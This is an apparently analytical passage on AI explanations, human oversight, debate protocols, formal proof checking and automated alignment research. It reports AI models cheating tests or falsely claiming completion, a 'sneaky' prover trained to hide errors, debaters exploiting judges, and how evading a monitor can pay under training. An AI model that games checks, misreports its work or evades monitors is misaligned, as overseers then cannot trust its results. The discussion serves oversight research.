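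Buijsman argues that there are reasons to want explanations even if only outcomes matter. Laws such as the AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems, so the outcome usually depends on what a person does with the system's answer. In a study Buijsman describes, Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked people whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then showed them the answers of a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. People were right 55.5 per cent of the time without its help and 53.9 per cent with it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time.

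Buijsman blames this stubbornness for the result, but it cannot be the whole explanation. On these figures, the system's accuracy was about 30 percentage points higher than the people's. If they had switched in 28 per cent of disagreements regardless of who was right, their accuracy should have risen by 0.28 × 30.5, or about 8.5 points. They must have been more likely to switch when the system was wrong than when it was right, unless the reviews they saw were unusually hard for the system.

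People can also trust a good system too much. Dell'Acqua (2022) asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with AI help. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate, because they spent less time on each candidate.

Explanations also help people correct mistakes. An applicant who accepts all the facts may still dispute the reasoning, but only if she knows what it was. Engineers also need to know why a system failed before they can repair it. Sometimes they can guess the cause, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, but other failures are harder to trace.

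Buijsman allows organisations to use opaque systems, but thinks a person should still be able to explain the final decision. Organisations should therefore avoid asking people to approve a system's verdict. One health insurer, for example, lets a system pay claims that score above a threshold and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without seeing any AI advice. Every customer whose claim the insurer refuses can then ask a person why.

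Nadia's bank could adopt this arrangement, but the loan officers would soon realise that the system had not approved any of the applications on their desks, and some would treat that as a bad sign. The bank could mix in a few applications that the system had approved, so that the officers couldn't infer the system's decision from receiving an application.

The hospital's plan comes close to the arrangement Buijsman wants to avoid, since doctors would act on the system's mark. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) tested an alternative in Swedish breast screening. They replaced one of the usual two radiologists with an AI system that read the images independently, and called a woman back if either reader flagged something. Screening found more cancers and took less of the radiologists' time, and a radiologist had still looked at every image and could say what she saw.

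### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Explanations can improve decisions only if they help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Most studies from before 2025 found that they did not. Da Silva cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in which people who could see how a simple model worked were no better at following its good advice and worse at correcting its large mistakes. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) found that explanations could make health-care providers more likely to follow wrong recommendations. Buijsman adds several studies from 2020 to 2023 that found little or no improvement when people saw counterfactuals or the factors that mattered most.

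Buijsman notes that the explanations in such studies also did not make people better at predicting the system's next answers. He infers that the explanations did not make people understand the system, and that real understanding might still help. That is possible, but a bank can only use the explanation tools that already exist.

Newer findings mostly agree. In 2026, Berger and colleagues found that expert dermatologists did no better with explanations than with plain advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, a November 2026 paper on displayed reasoning, gathers other researchers' experiments and reports none of its own. In one by Xu and colleagues, AI-written explanations of skin diagnoses made lay people more likely to go along with the system, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its wrong advice. In an earlier study, some people who saw an explanation that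 contradicted known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

Ding and colleagues (2025) tested a simple kind of explanation, the citations in chatbot answers. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were chosen at random. But trust fell among people who checked the citations, so the citations helped only those who used them to test the answer.

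Explanations have also reduced over-reliance in other studies where they made answers easier to test. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with a simulated AI and found that they relied less on its wrong answers when its explanations made the suggested route easy to check. De Jong and colleagues (2025) reduced over-reliance with partial explanations that left people some of the work. Spatola (2024) gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that offered either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on it more and kept relying on it after its answers got worse.

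The value of a quicker check depends on how much time a reviewer has. Suppose a bank's system refuses loans to 100 people, 10 of them wrongly, and a loan officer can find 9 of the 10 mistakes by spending 40 minutes on each file. With explanations that name the decisive facts, she can compare those facts with the applicant's bank statements in 4 minutes per file, but she will find only 5 of the mistakes. If she has 400 minutes in total, she can review 10 files fully and find 0.9 mistakes on average, or use the explanations to check all 100 files and find 5. But if she has time to review every file fully and stops after 4 minutes on each because she has the explanations, she will find 5 mistakes instead of 9.

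An explanation makes a decision easier to check only if it points to something the person can compare with an independent source. Nadia can check "You missed a payment on 3 March" against her own records, but she has nothing to compare with the 5 in "Your debts added 5 points". A coloured patch showing where the system found a problem may save a radiologist some searching, but it doesn't help the hospital's board. A chatbot's displayed reasoning helps when it contains a sum the reader can redo, whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer.

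People also need a motive to check. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites research by Chapekis and colleagues (2026) on Google's AI search summaries. Fewer than 1 per cent of people clicked through to a source, although it takes one click. This may be sensible, since most searches matter little. Nadia has a much stronger motive to check her refusal than the loan officer does, which is a good reason to send her the explanation as well.

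### What explaining does to the experts

Explanations can waste time and lead to misplaced trust. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, argues that having to give them can also make experts worse at their work. He starts from Onora O'Neill's warning that people who know the public will read their reasons will invent suitable ones. In O'Neill's account, the experts still act as before. Nguyen thinks they may also limit themselves to actions they can justify to people without their training.

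For much of its existence, the rating service Charity Navigator scored charities mainly on their overhead, meaning how much of their donations they spent on staff and administration. Donors could easily understand this measure, and low overhead sounds good. Charities competed to reduce it, and some ended up with too few workers to do their job well. Their managers may have known that another accountant or nurse would help more people, but they could not show this in the score.

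Suppose an experienced radiologist at the hospital feels that a patch on a scan looks wrong but cannot say why. If, each time she orders another scan, the board asks for a written reason that its members can understand, she might, as O'Neill predicts, write down a more presentable reason than her real one. Or, as Nguyen fears, she might stop acting on such feelings, even if they are usually right.

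An organisation that has to explain its AI system faces the same pressure. A bank might drop an accurate predictor because customers would find it strange. Sometimes it should, because a predictor such as an applicant's postcode may be a stand-in for race. But if the bank drops every predictor it cannot easily explain, it will wrongly refuse some applicants whom the more accurate system would have accepted.

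The acceptance constraint carries this risk when it applies to an expert's first-order reasons. The radiologist could instead give the board a second-order reason, such as how often her suspicions have turned out to be right. But second-order reasons can distort her work too. Overhead, for example, was meant as a second-order reason to trust a charity, and managers damaged their charities to lower it. A measure is safer if experts can improve their score only by doing better work.

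Nguyen does not want to abolish transparency. He accepts that unexplained judgement leaves room for bias and corruption as well as skill, and that outsiders often have good reason for distrust. He also says that transparency towards other experts intrudes less than transparency towards the public. Another radiologist, for example, may recognise what her colleague saw without needing it in plain words. Review by another expert protects the skill, but patients then have to trust the second radiologist too, and the two may share blind spots.

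To an outsider, a skilled hunch looks much like a prejudice. A loan officer who distrusts people from certain streets may feel as sure as the radiologist does. Results, where they exist, can show which is which. The hospital can let the radiologist act on a feeling she cannot put into words, because further tests will show how often she was right. The bank doesn't learn whether the people it refuses would have repaid, so it has less excuse for refusing Nadia on grounds it cannot explain to her, unless it sometimes lends to people its system would refuse and checks how many repay.

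## Breaking an expert claim into steps a non-expert can judge

Nadia cannot follow her bank's system, but she can check a missed payment against her own records. Some AI researchers hope to extend this kind of check to conclusions that only an expert could judge as a whole. An expert's conclusion usually rests on smaller claims, which rest on still smaller ones, and an outsider may be able to check some of the smallest herself. If every branch of the argument ended in claims an outsider could check, the argument would meet the acceptance constraint with first-order reasons. The hospital's accountant would then have grounds for the conclusion itself and would not need to trust its source.

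An argument that starts from what an accountant knows and ends with a claim about radiology could have thousands of steps, more than she can check in the one evening she has. She needs a way to find out whether all the steps are sound by checking very few of them.

### A debate between two AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a method in *AI Safety via Debate*. Two equally capable AI systems take opposite sides of a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which is right. A debate that breaks an argument down goes like this:

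1. The first system gives an answer and the claims that support it.
2. The second system attacks the claim it thinks weakest.
3. The first system defends that claim by dividing it into smaller ones, and the second attacks the weakest of those.
4. They continue until they reach a claim that the judge can settle for herself.
5. She rules on that claim alone, and her ruling decides the debate.

Suppose the hospital board asks whether the scan-reading system will miss fewer cancers next year than the radiologists would. System A answers yes and gives three reasons: the scan-reading system missed 20 of 100 known cancers on last year's scans, the radiologists missed 26 of the same 100, and next year's scans will be like last year's. System B disputes the third reason. A replies that the hospital will serve the same towns and use the same scanners. B disputes the claim about the scanners and produces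 a purchase order for two new ones. The accountant, who knows how to read a purchase order, sees that the new scanners arrive in January and rules for B.

Her ruling shows that A's argument fails, but the scan-reading system may still work well with the new scanners. If A had known of a test on scans from the new scanners, it could have used that test instead.

Debate requires the judge to check only a small part of the argument. If each claim rests on ten smaller ones and it takes six rounds to reach a claim she can settle, the full argument has a million claims at the bottom, and the debaters' choices lead her to one of them. She has a first-order reason to accept or reject that claim. Her reason to accept the other 999,999 is only second-order, namely that an opponent who could have won by exposing a flaw in them chose to attack a different claim. Goldman's novice uses similar evidence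 when she watches how well two experts answer each other's objections. Debate is meant to strengthen that evidence by giving each side a reason to find the other's mistakes.

Irving and colleagues compared debate with a result in the theory of computation. Without a debate, a judge with limited time who checks a proposed solution can settle the problems in a class called NP, whose solutions are easy to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in the larger class PSPACE, which includes working out who wins many board games. Real debaters are not perfect, so the comparison shows what debate could achieve at best.

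Their experiment was much simpler. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two debaters saw the whole image, each claimed it showed a different digit, and they took turns revealing pixels. When the debaters chose six pixels, the judge was right 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent for six random pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2 and 48.2 per cent. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them, so every argument ended in evidence the judge could rely on.

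### Experiments with weaker judges

Later experiments used text instead of pixels. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave two AI debaters a story that the judge could not read. The debaters argued for different answers to a question about the story, and the judge could see which of their quotations came from it. AI judges were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent without a debate, and human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent.

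These judges mainly lacked information, which the debaters supplied. An overseer who has all the information may still be unable to understand it, like a board member looking at a scan. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested this harder case on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. Weaker AI judges did better with a debate than with a single AI adviser. But when the judges had all the information, debate did not consistently beat letting them answer alone.

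Researchers use the term "consultancy" for an arrangement with a single adviser, like the board's meeting with the head of radiology. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that human judges were often wrong under consultancy because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. But in many of these experiments the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy look worse than it would be with an adviser who usually tries to be right.

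In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used a fairer comparison. One AI system solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. In the debates, a second system chose whether to agree with the solution or criticise it, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers tried five pairings of debaters and judges. In three of them, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as they did without the critic.

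In the other two pairings the critic made no difference. These critics were no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges treated the critics' statements as testimony to summarise. Once a critic had spoken, these judges checked the solution themselves much less often. They had started deferring to the critic, and debate works only if the judge doesn't defer. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but Elasky and colleagues suggest asking, before relying on a debate, whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and whether the judge will check what the critic says.

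They also found that further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the first criticism. On these tasks a critic can often settle the matter at once, for example by giving an input that makes a program fail, so the judge doesn't need to work through a long series of smaller and smaller claims.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on human judges. Its experiments collected 507 judgements from people without expertise in the topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate in which each side made three short contributions, and chose again. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while hearing one adviser did not improve it.

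Since there were only two statements, random guessing would have been right half the time. People who had read a debate were still wrong in more than four cases out of ten, which is a poor basis for approving anything important. Combining several judges in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion among AI judges could do harm, because on panels of identical models, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

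The AI judges gained less from debate than the people did. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 per cent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, although the fall may have been due to chance.

The judges in these experiments, both human and AI, read a short exchange and chose a side. None of them ruled on a single small claim at the end of a long argument, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether the million-step version would work.

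Researchers also use debate to train AI systems, by rewarding the debater that the judge prefers. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that, compared with ordinary training on AI feedback, this makes a system less likely to earn high marks without doing its task properly. They also cite a study by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, since the training rewards whatever wins the judge's approval.

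### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

Debate relies on the honest debater being able to find the false claim. In 2020, after watching people debate, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a way this can fail, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can divide a conclusion into many claims, only one of which is false, and neither side can work out which.

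For example, suppose a dishonest system claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The system sorts every possible divisor up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor. An honest system can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, so one of the 1,000 claims must be false. But the test does not reveal the divisors, and identifying the false claim would require finding the smaller prime, which no publicly known method can do in a reasonable time. If the honest system attacks a range at random, it will attack a true claim and lose 999 times out of 1,000.

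Here the honest system could win by showing the judge the test, if the rules let it present its own argument. In other subjects, it may have good grounds for doubting a conclusion but no short proof against it. The judge then has a long argument in which nobody has found a mistake, and she cannot tell it from a sound one. If she accepts such arguments, a dishonest system can deceive her, and if she rejects them, she loses every sound conclusion that needs a long argument.

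Adeimantus complained that Socrates led people astray by a series of small slips. A listener more skilled in argument might have found them, but that skill would not help against an obfuscated argument when its flaws would take anyone too long to find.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues, has the second system estimate how likely each claim is to be true instead of finding the false one. The first system may challenge any of the estimates. In the example, the second system could give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9 per cent. If the claims were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, which is too low to support the conclusion that the number is prime. The first system cannot gain much by challenging an estimate, because 999 of the estimates are almost right and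 it does not know which one is wrong.

A dishonest estimator could use the same method against a sound argument with 1,000 essential steps. Giving each step a probability of 99.9 per cent instead of 99.99 per cent would lower the conclusion's probability from 90 per cent to 37 per cent. The protocol's guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small changes to the estimates do not overturn the conclusion. An argument may be stable if several separate lines of evidence support its conclusion, but not if the conclusion depends on every step in a long chain. Some research judgements, such as which of two projects looks more promising, may not divide into steps at all.

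### Training systems to write solutions that others can check

Mistakes are easier to find in a clearly written solution. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) tried to train AI systems to write this way, using school mathematics problems. A "helpful" prover earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced a small, weak verifier, while a "sneaky" prover earned one for wrong solutions that convinced it. The researchers repeatedly retrained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

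Over several rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although they took no part in the training. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the training also produced a system that was good at hiding mistakes from people. Elasky and colleagues point out that the method aims at reasoning a reader can follow, which does not guarantee a true conclusion.

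A system trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than one that also had to convince the verifier. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on what the overseer does with the solutions. Suppose one system is right on 90 problems out of 100, but nobody can follow its work, so the overseer accepts everything and is right 90 per cent of the time. A clearer system is right on only 85, but the overseer catches 12 of its 15 mistakes and wrongly rejects 3 correct solutions. She accepts 85 solutions, of which 82 are correct, or about 96 per cent, and has to solve the other 15 problems some other way. If she would not have checked any solutions, she should choose the first system.

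### Proofs that a computer checks

In a debate, the judge sees one step and relies on the contest between the debaters for the rest. In mathematics, a computer can check every step. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) explains that any mathematical proof can be divided into steps small and routine enough for a program to check. Many mathematicians now do this with Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems write out definitions, theorems and complete proofs. In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe how Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, checks proofs from sources nobody needs to trust. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms, and *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) notes that nobody has to read the proof to know this.

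Mathematicians need such help because they are overseers too. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in the subject, since no researcher can personally verify every result. AI has made this problem worse. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, written in about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any human to check by reading. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran the code and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

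Someone deciding whether to believe the result needs to trust only that the checking program works correctly and that the formal statement matches the question people were asking.

The first is fairly easy to support with ordinary beliefs. Lean has had bugs, including one that could have let it accept a false proof. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. This is the same argument as the one for independent second opinions, and it has the same weakness, because a mistake in the logical rules that all the versions follow would affect them all. Running the check can also take equipment that few people own. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines. When the company asked a mathematician to look at it, his computer ran out of memory, and the company then gave him temporary access to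 one with 96 processor cores.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a theorem because the proof checker Lean accepted it is still basically an appeal to authority. He borrows the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's idea that a proof is a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who concedes only when forced to. Lean automates the sceptic's part, but Friedman thinks a mathematician does not know that a theorem is true until she has played that part herself.

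Friedman is right that accepting a proof because Lean has checked it is deference, but Lean is an unusually easy authority to examine. A person deferring to a famous mathematician has to trust his skill on this problem, his care and his honesty, while someone deferring to Lean has to trust a short program that checks every proof the same way and that anyone can test. Most people also cannot meet Friedman's standard, however the proof is written, because playing the sceptic takes mathematical training.

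### Whether the theorem is the one people asked about

Establishing that the formal statement matches the question is harder. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. A short Lean statement that seems to express the theorem is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. Lean still accepts it as a properly formed statement, though it would not accept a proof of it.

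Anyone who can do the sum can see this mistake once somebody points to the zero. A critic could therefore expose many bad statements to a non-expert by giving a counterexample to each, as in a debate. She could not confirm that a statement is right this way, because a search that finds no counterexample may have missed one.

Some statements are also very long. An AI-written proof classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra, and the file that states the result draws on more than 250,000 lines of Lean. To check what the statement means, an expert needs to read only the definitions, which take up about 5,600 lines, or 2 per cent of the total. But when Xena published the post in November 2026, its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions in the classification.

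In other cases the code proves something other than the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, or 13 per cent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who knew only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume that a computer had checked its main result.

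The written proof may also differ from the formal one. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with a long paper and a Lean proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the paper and the Lean proof do not correspond. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to learn from the paper, because Lean has not checked the argument she is reading, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

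Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical writing. People resolve most of them easily, but the result means that someone who understands the subject has to compare the words with the code.

### What the Yang–Mills committee had to decide

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI model had proved that the theory is mathematically well defined, which is part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. Five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, examined the result before releasing it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said on 3 November that they were checking whether the Lean code's definitions and problem statements were standard in physics and mathematics,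 and whether the code agreed with the informal argument.

A week later they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the code has about a million lines and the written proof has 1,147 pages, which the committee members "do not claim to fully understand". Without Lean, experts could not have vouched for a proof they did not fully understand.

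In the committee's statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test was true but slightly too weak. It did not establish that the model's construction was Yang–Mills theory, just as proving that something has four wheels does not establish that it is a car. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them. No counterexample could have shown a layperson this problem, because the weak theorem had none. Noticing it required knowing what else a Yang–Mills theory has to satisfy.

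They also judged that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the proof relies on. Lean does not check whether earlier work is properly credited or whether a theorem is important.

Experts have since disagreed about whether the theorem answers the prize question. Peter Woit, who writes a blog on mathematics and physics, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it does not. The official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless the prover also establishes further properties of the theory, and Woit says that OpenAI's proof is of the excluded kind. Jaffe is on the committee that accepted the proof, and Witten has called it a "very important milestone". In a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit objects that a related construction, which OpenAI described as a completion of the Standard Model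 of particle physics, contains no Higgs field, an essential part of that model.

A non-expert cannot settle this dispute by running Lean again, because Woit does not claim that the code contains an error. She still has to compare the experts by their credentials, interests and records, but she needs their judgement on a much smaller question than she did before computers could check proofs. She can ask them whether certain definitions match what physicists mean, and rely on Lean's kernel to check the million lines of reasoning.

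The hospital board cannot use this method for its main question. A programmer could prove that the scan-reading software follows its specification, but Lean could not prove that the software recognises tumours, because there is no formal definition of a tumour.

### Whether a system's stated argument withstands questioning

Moral questions have no formal definitions and often no agreed answers, so neither Lean nor a record of correct verdicts can help an overseer judge a system's moral advice. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) tested whether AI models can defend the arguments they give. They asked nine models what to do in 200 moral dilemmas. An AI judge identified the type of argument each model had used and asked the critical questions that Walton and other theorists attach to that type. For instance, a model that recommends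 an action because it serves some value may have to say whether another action would serve that value better.

Two AI judges then marked the answers on whether the claims were reasonable to believe, were relevant and gave enough support to the conclusion. In 89.6 per cent of cases the judges agreed on whether a defence had failed, and people settled the rest. About 18 per cent of the defences got the lowest mark on at least one measure, and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for two thirds of these failures. The models rarely contradicted themselves or went off topic. Usually they failed by adding so many qualifications under questioning that their original reasons no longer supported the verdict.

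Such a retreat may be justified. A doctor improves her advice when she admits that it depends on the patient's wishes, and Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their marks cannot distinguish a justified concession from an evasion.

They also compared two texts from each model, the reasoning it produced before its verdict and the justification it then gave the reader. The models defended the earlier reasoning slightly better, by about 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the difference may come from the test, because a model could see both texts when defending its reasoning but only the justification when defending that.

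The change in the type of argument matters more to an overseer. Depending on the model, the reasoning and the justification used different types of argument in 20 to 42 per cent of the dilemmas. Appeals to consequences made up about 8 per cent of the arguments in the reasoning and 16 per cent in the justifications. A single AI model classified the arguments, so some of these changes may be due to inconsistent classification. If most are real, a person who questions a justification will often be testing an argument that the model did not use to reach its verdict. The lawyer on the hospital board is in the same position when she hears about a licence but the head of radiology was relying on a trial.

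The test is better for rejecting bad arguments than for confirming verdicts. If a model contradicts itself or relies on a false premise, a patient reader can see that its argument has failed, whatever her own moral views. But two models could defend opposite verdicts equally well, so a good defence does not show that the verdict is right. GPT-5.4 did best, with failures in only 1 per cent of its defences. However, OpenAI encrypts that model's reasoning, so nobody outside the company could compare these defences with the reasoning that came before them.

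## Handing safety research and safety judgements to AI systems

People who doubt a model's moral advice can still ask human experts about it, but they may soon lose that option on questions of AI safety. AI companies expect to hand much of their safety research to AI systems. The researchers who now understand that research best would then be in the hospital board's position, approving conclusions they cannot check.

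Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Companies already use AI for part of their overall research. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), AI is automating parts of the company's AI research and development, but humans remain involved.

### One generation assesses the next

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the handover might go, drawing on plans that other researchers have proposed. Developers first satisfy themselves that today's system, Agent 0, is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Many copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers on making its successor, Agent 1, safe. They finish with an overall safety assessment, which uses all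 the evidence to estimate the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys Agent 1, which helps to assess Agent 2, and so on.

At first, the AI systems run experiments and build tests, while humans choose what to study, judge how far the results apply and put the assessment together. Later, the systems also propose theories and measures of success, and write more and more of the assessment in concepts unfamiliar to humans. Humans then do roughly what a funding body does when it evaluates the results of a grant.

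People's reasons for trusting Agent 5 depend on research by Agent 4, which they trust because of research by Agent 3, and so on back to whatever humans could establish about Agent 0 for themselves. Even a chain of good assessments becomes unreliable as it gets longer. If each assessment has a 95 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues add that each assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge the next agent's research well enough to assess the agent after that.

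Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents with no hidden objective could still produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. Agent 0 could be scheming after all and sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to make the next agent safe, though people would then at least know that they had failed.

### Tasks on which human judgement goes wrong

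Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. Others have no clear criteria, but people still judge them well. Almost anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, though nobody can define exactly what a bus looks like. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a third kind, hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

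Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in it without good evidence. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 eventually led physicists to give it up. The mistake lasted for decades but did little harm, and physicists corrected it because they could keep testing their ideas. By contrast, a company that wrongly concludes that a very capable AI system is safe may discover the mistake only after deploying the system, when it could be too late to correct.

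Alignment researchers also cannot directly measure what they care about, because they cannot put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Instead, they test systems for honesty, look for signs of deception in their internal activity, and train weaker models to misbehave so that they can practise detecting it. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the real system. For example, a method that reliably finds a hidden goal researchers planted in a small model may or may not find one that arose by itself in a much larger model. A layperson can understand that question, but nobody can look up the answer later, whereas a hospital can learn of its mistake when a missed tumour comes to light.

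### Errors that reviewers miss

Human researchers also make mistakes on these tasks, so Bowkis and colleagues need to show that mistakes in AI-written research would be harder to find. Their main reason for thinking so is that developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of.

Suppose a batch of AI-written papers contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch nine in ten of the obvious errors and one in ten of the subtle ones. They catch 82 of the 100. The developer then trains the system on the reviewers' verdicts until it no longer makes the errors they caught. The next batch contains 9 obvious errors and 9 subtle ones, and the reviewers catch about 9 of these 18. The papers have improved, but the reviewers now catch only half of the errors. If they assumed they were still catching 82%, they would think they had missed about 2 errors when they had missed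 about 9.

Training does more damage when an error helps the system win approval. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses systems that earn a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 30 per cent of the time and earns 1 point when it does, an average of 0.3 points. A system that cheats earns 1 point unless the monitor catches it, which happens 20 per cent of the time, and then it loses 2 points. Cheating therefore earns 0.4 points on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2), and training will favour it. If the monitor caught 30 per cent of the cheating, honest attempts would earn more, but Baum points out that further training can also make a system better at evading the monitor.

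Existing models sometimes cheat on tasks they cannot complete honestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures from 2026 showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 per cent of samples. The developers could recognise these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, but nobody would know whether an open question in alignment was impossible to answer.

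AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would. An agent that writes a test for scheming might save it as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the system being tested. A reviewer could spot that, but models can recognise who wrote a text from clues too slight for people to notice, so a test's style might also reveal that it is a test. Reviewers would have far more papers to read and less time for each. And if an agent invents a flawed measure of safety, the flaw will affect all later research aimed at scoring well on it.

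Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect that people will miss more errors in AI research than in human research, but they do not measure the difference. To try to measure it, *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a short 2026 post, proposes giving safety researchers faulty AI work without telling them and counting how many flaws they find, although its author now thinks the original design mostly doesn't work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help. The result would show how often this kind of review catches a known error, which is a second-order reason that even the hospital's accountant could understand. The measured rate would probably be too optimistic, because the planted errors would be ones that somebody had thought to ask for.

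### Ten studies that share an assumption

Individual studies can be sound and the overall assessment still wrong, if whoever combines them treats them as more independent than they are.

Suppose ten studies all conclude that Agent 5 is not scheming. A study misleads if it would reach this conclusion even about an agent that was scheming, and each study has a 10 per cent chance of misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. Now suppose that each study still has a 10 per cent chance of misleading, but all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and all ten would mislead if it were. The chance that all ten mislead is then at least 5 per cent, which is at least 500 million times as high as when the studies are independent.

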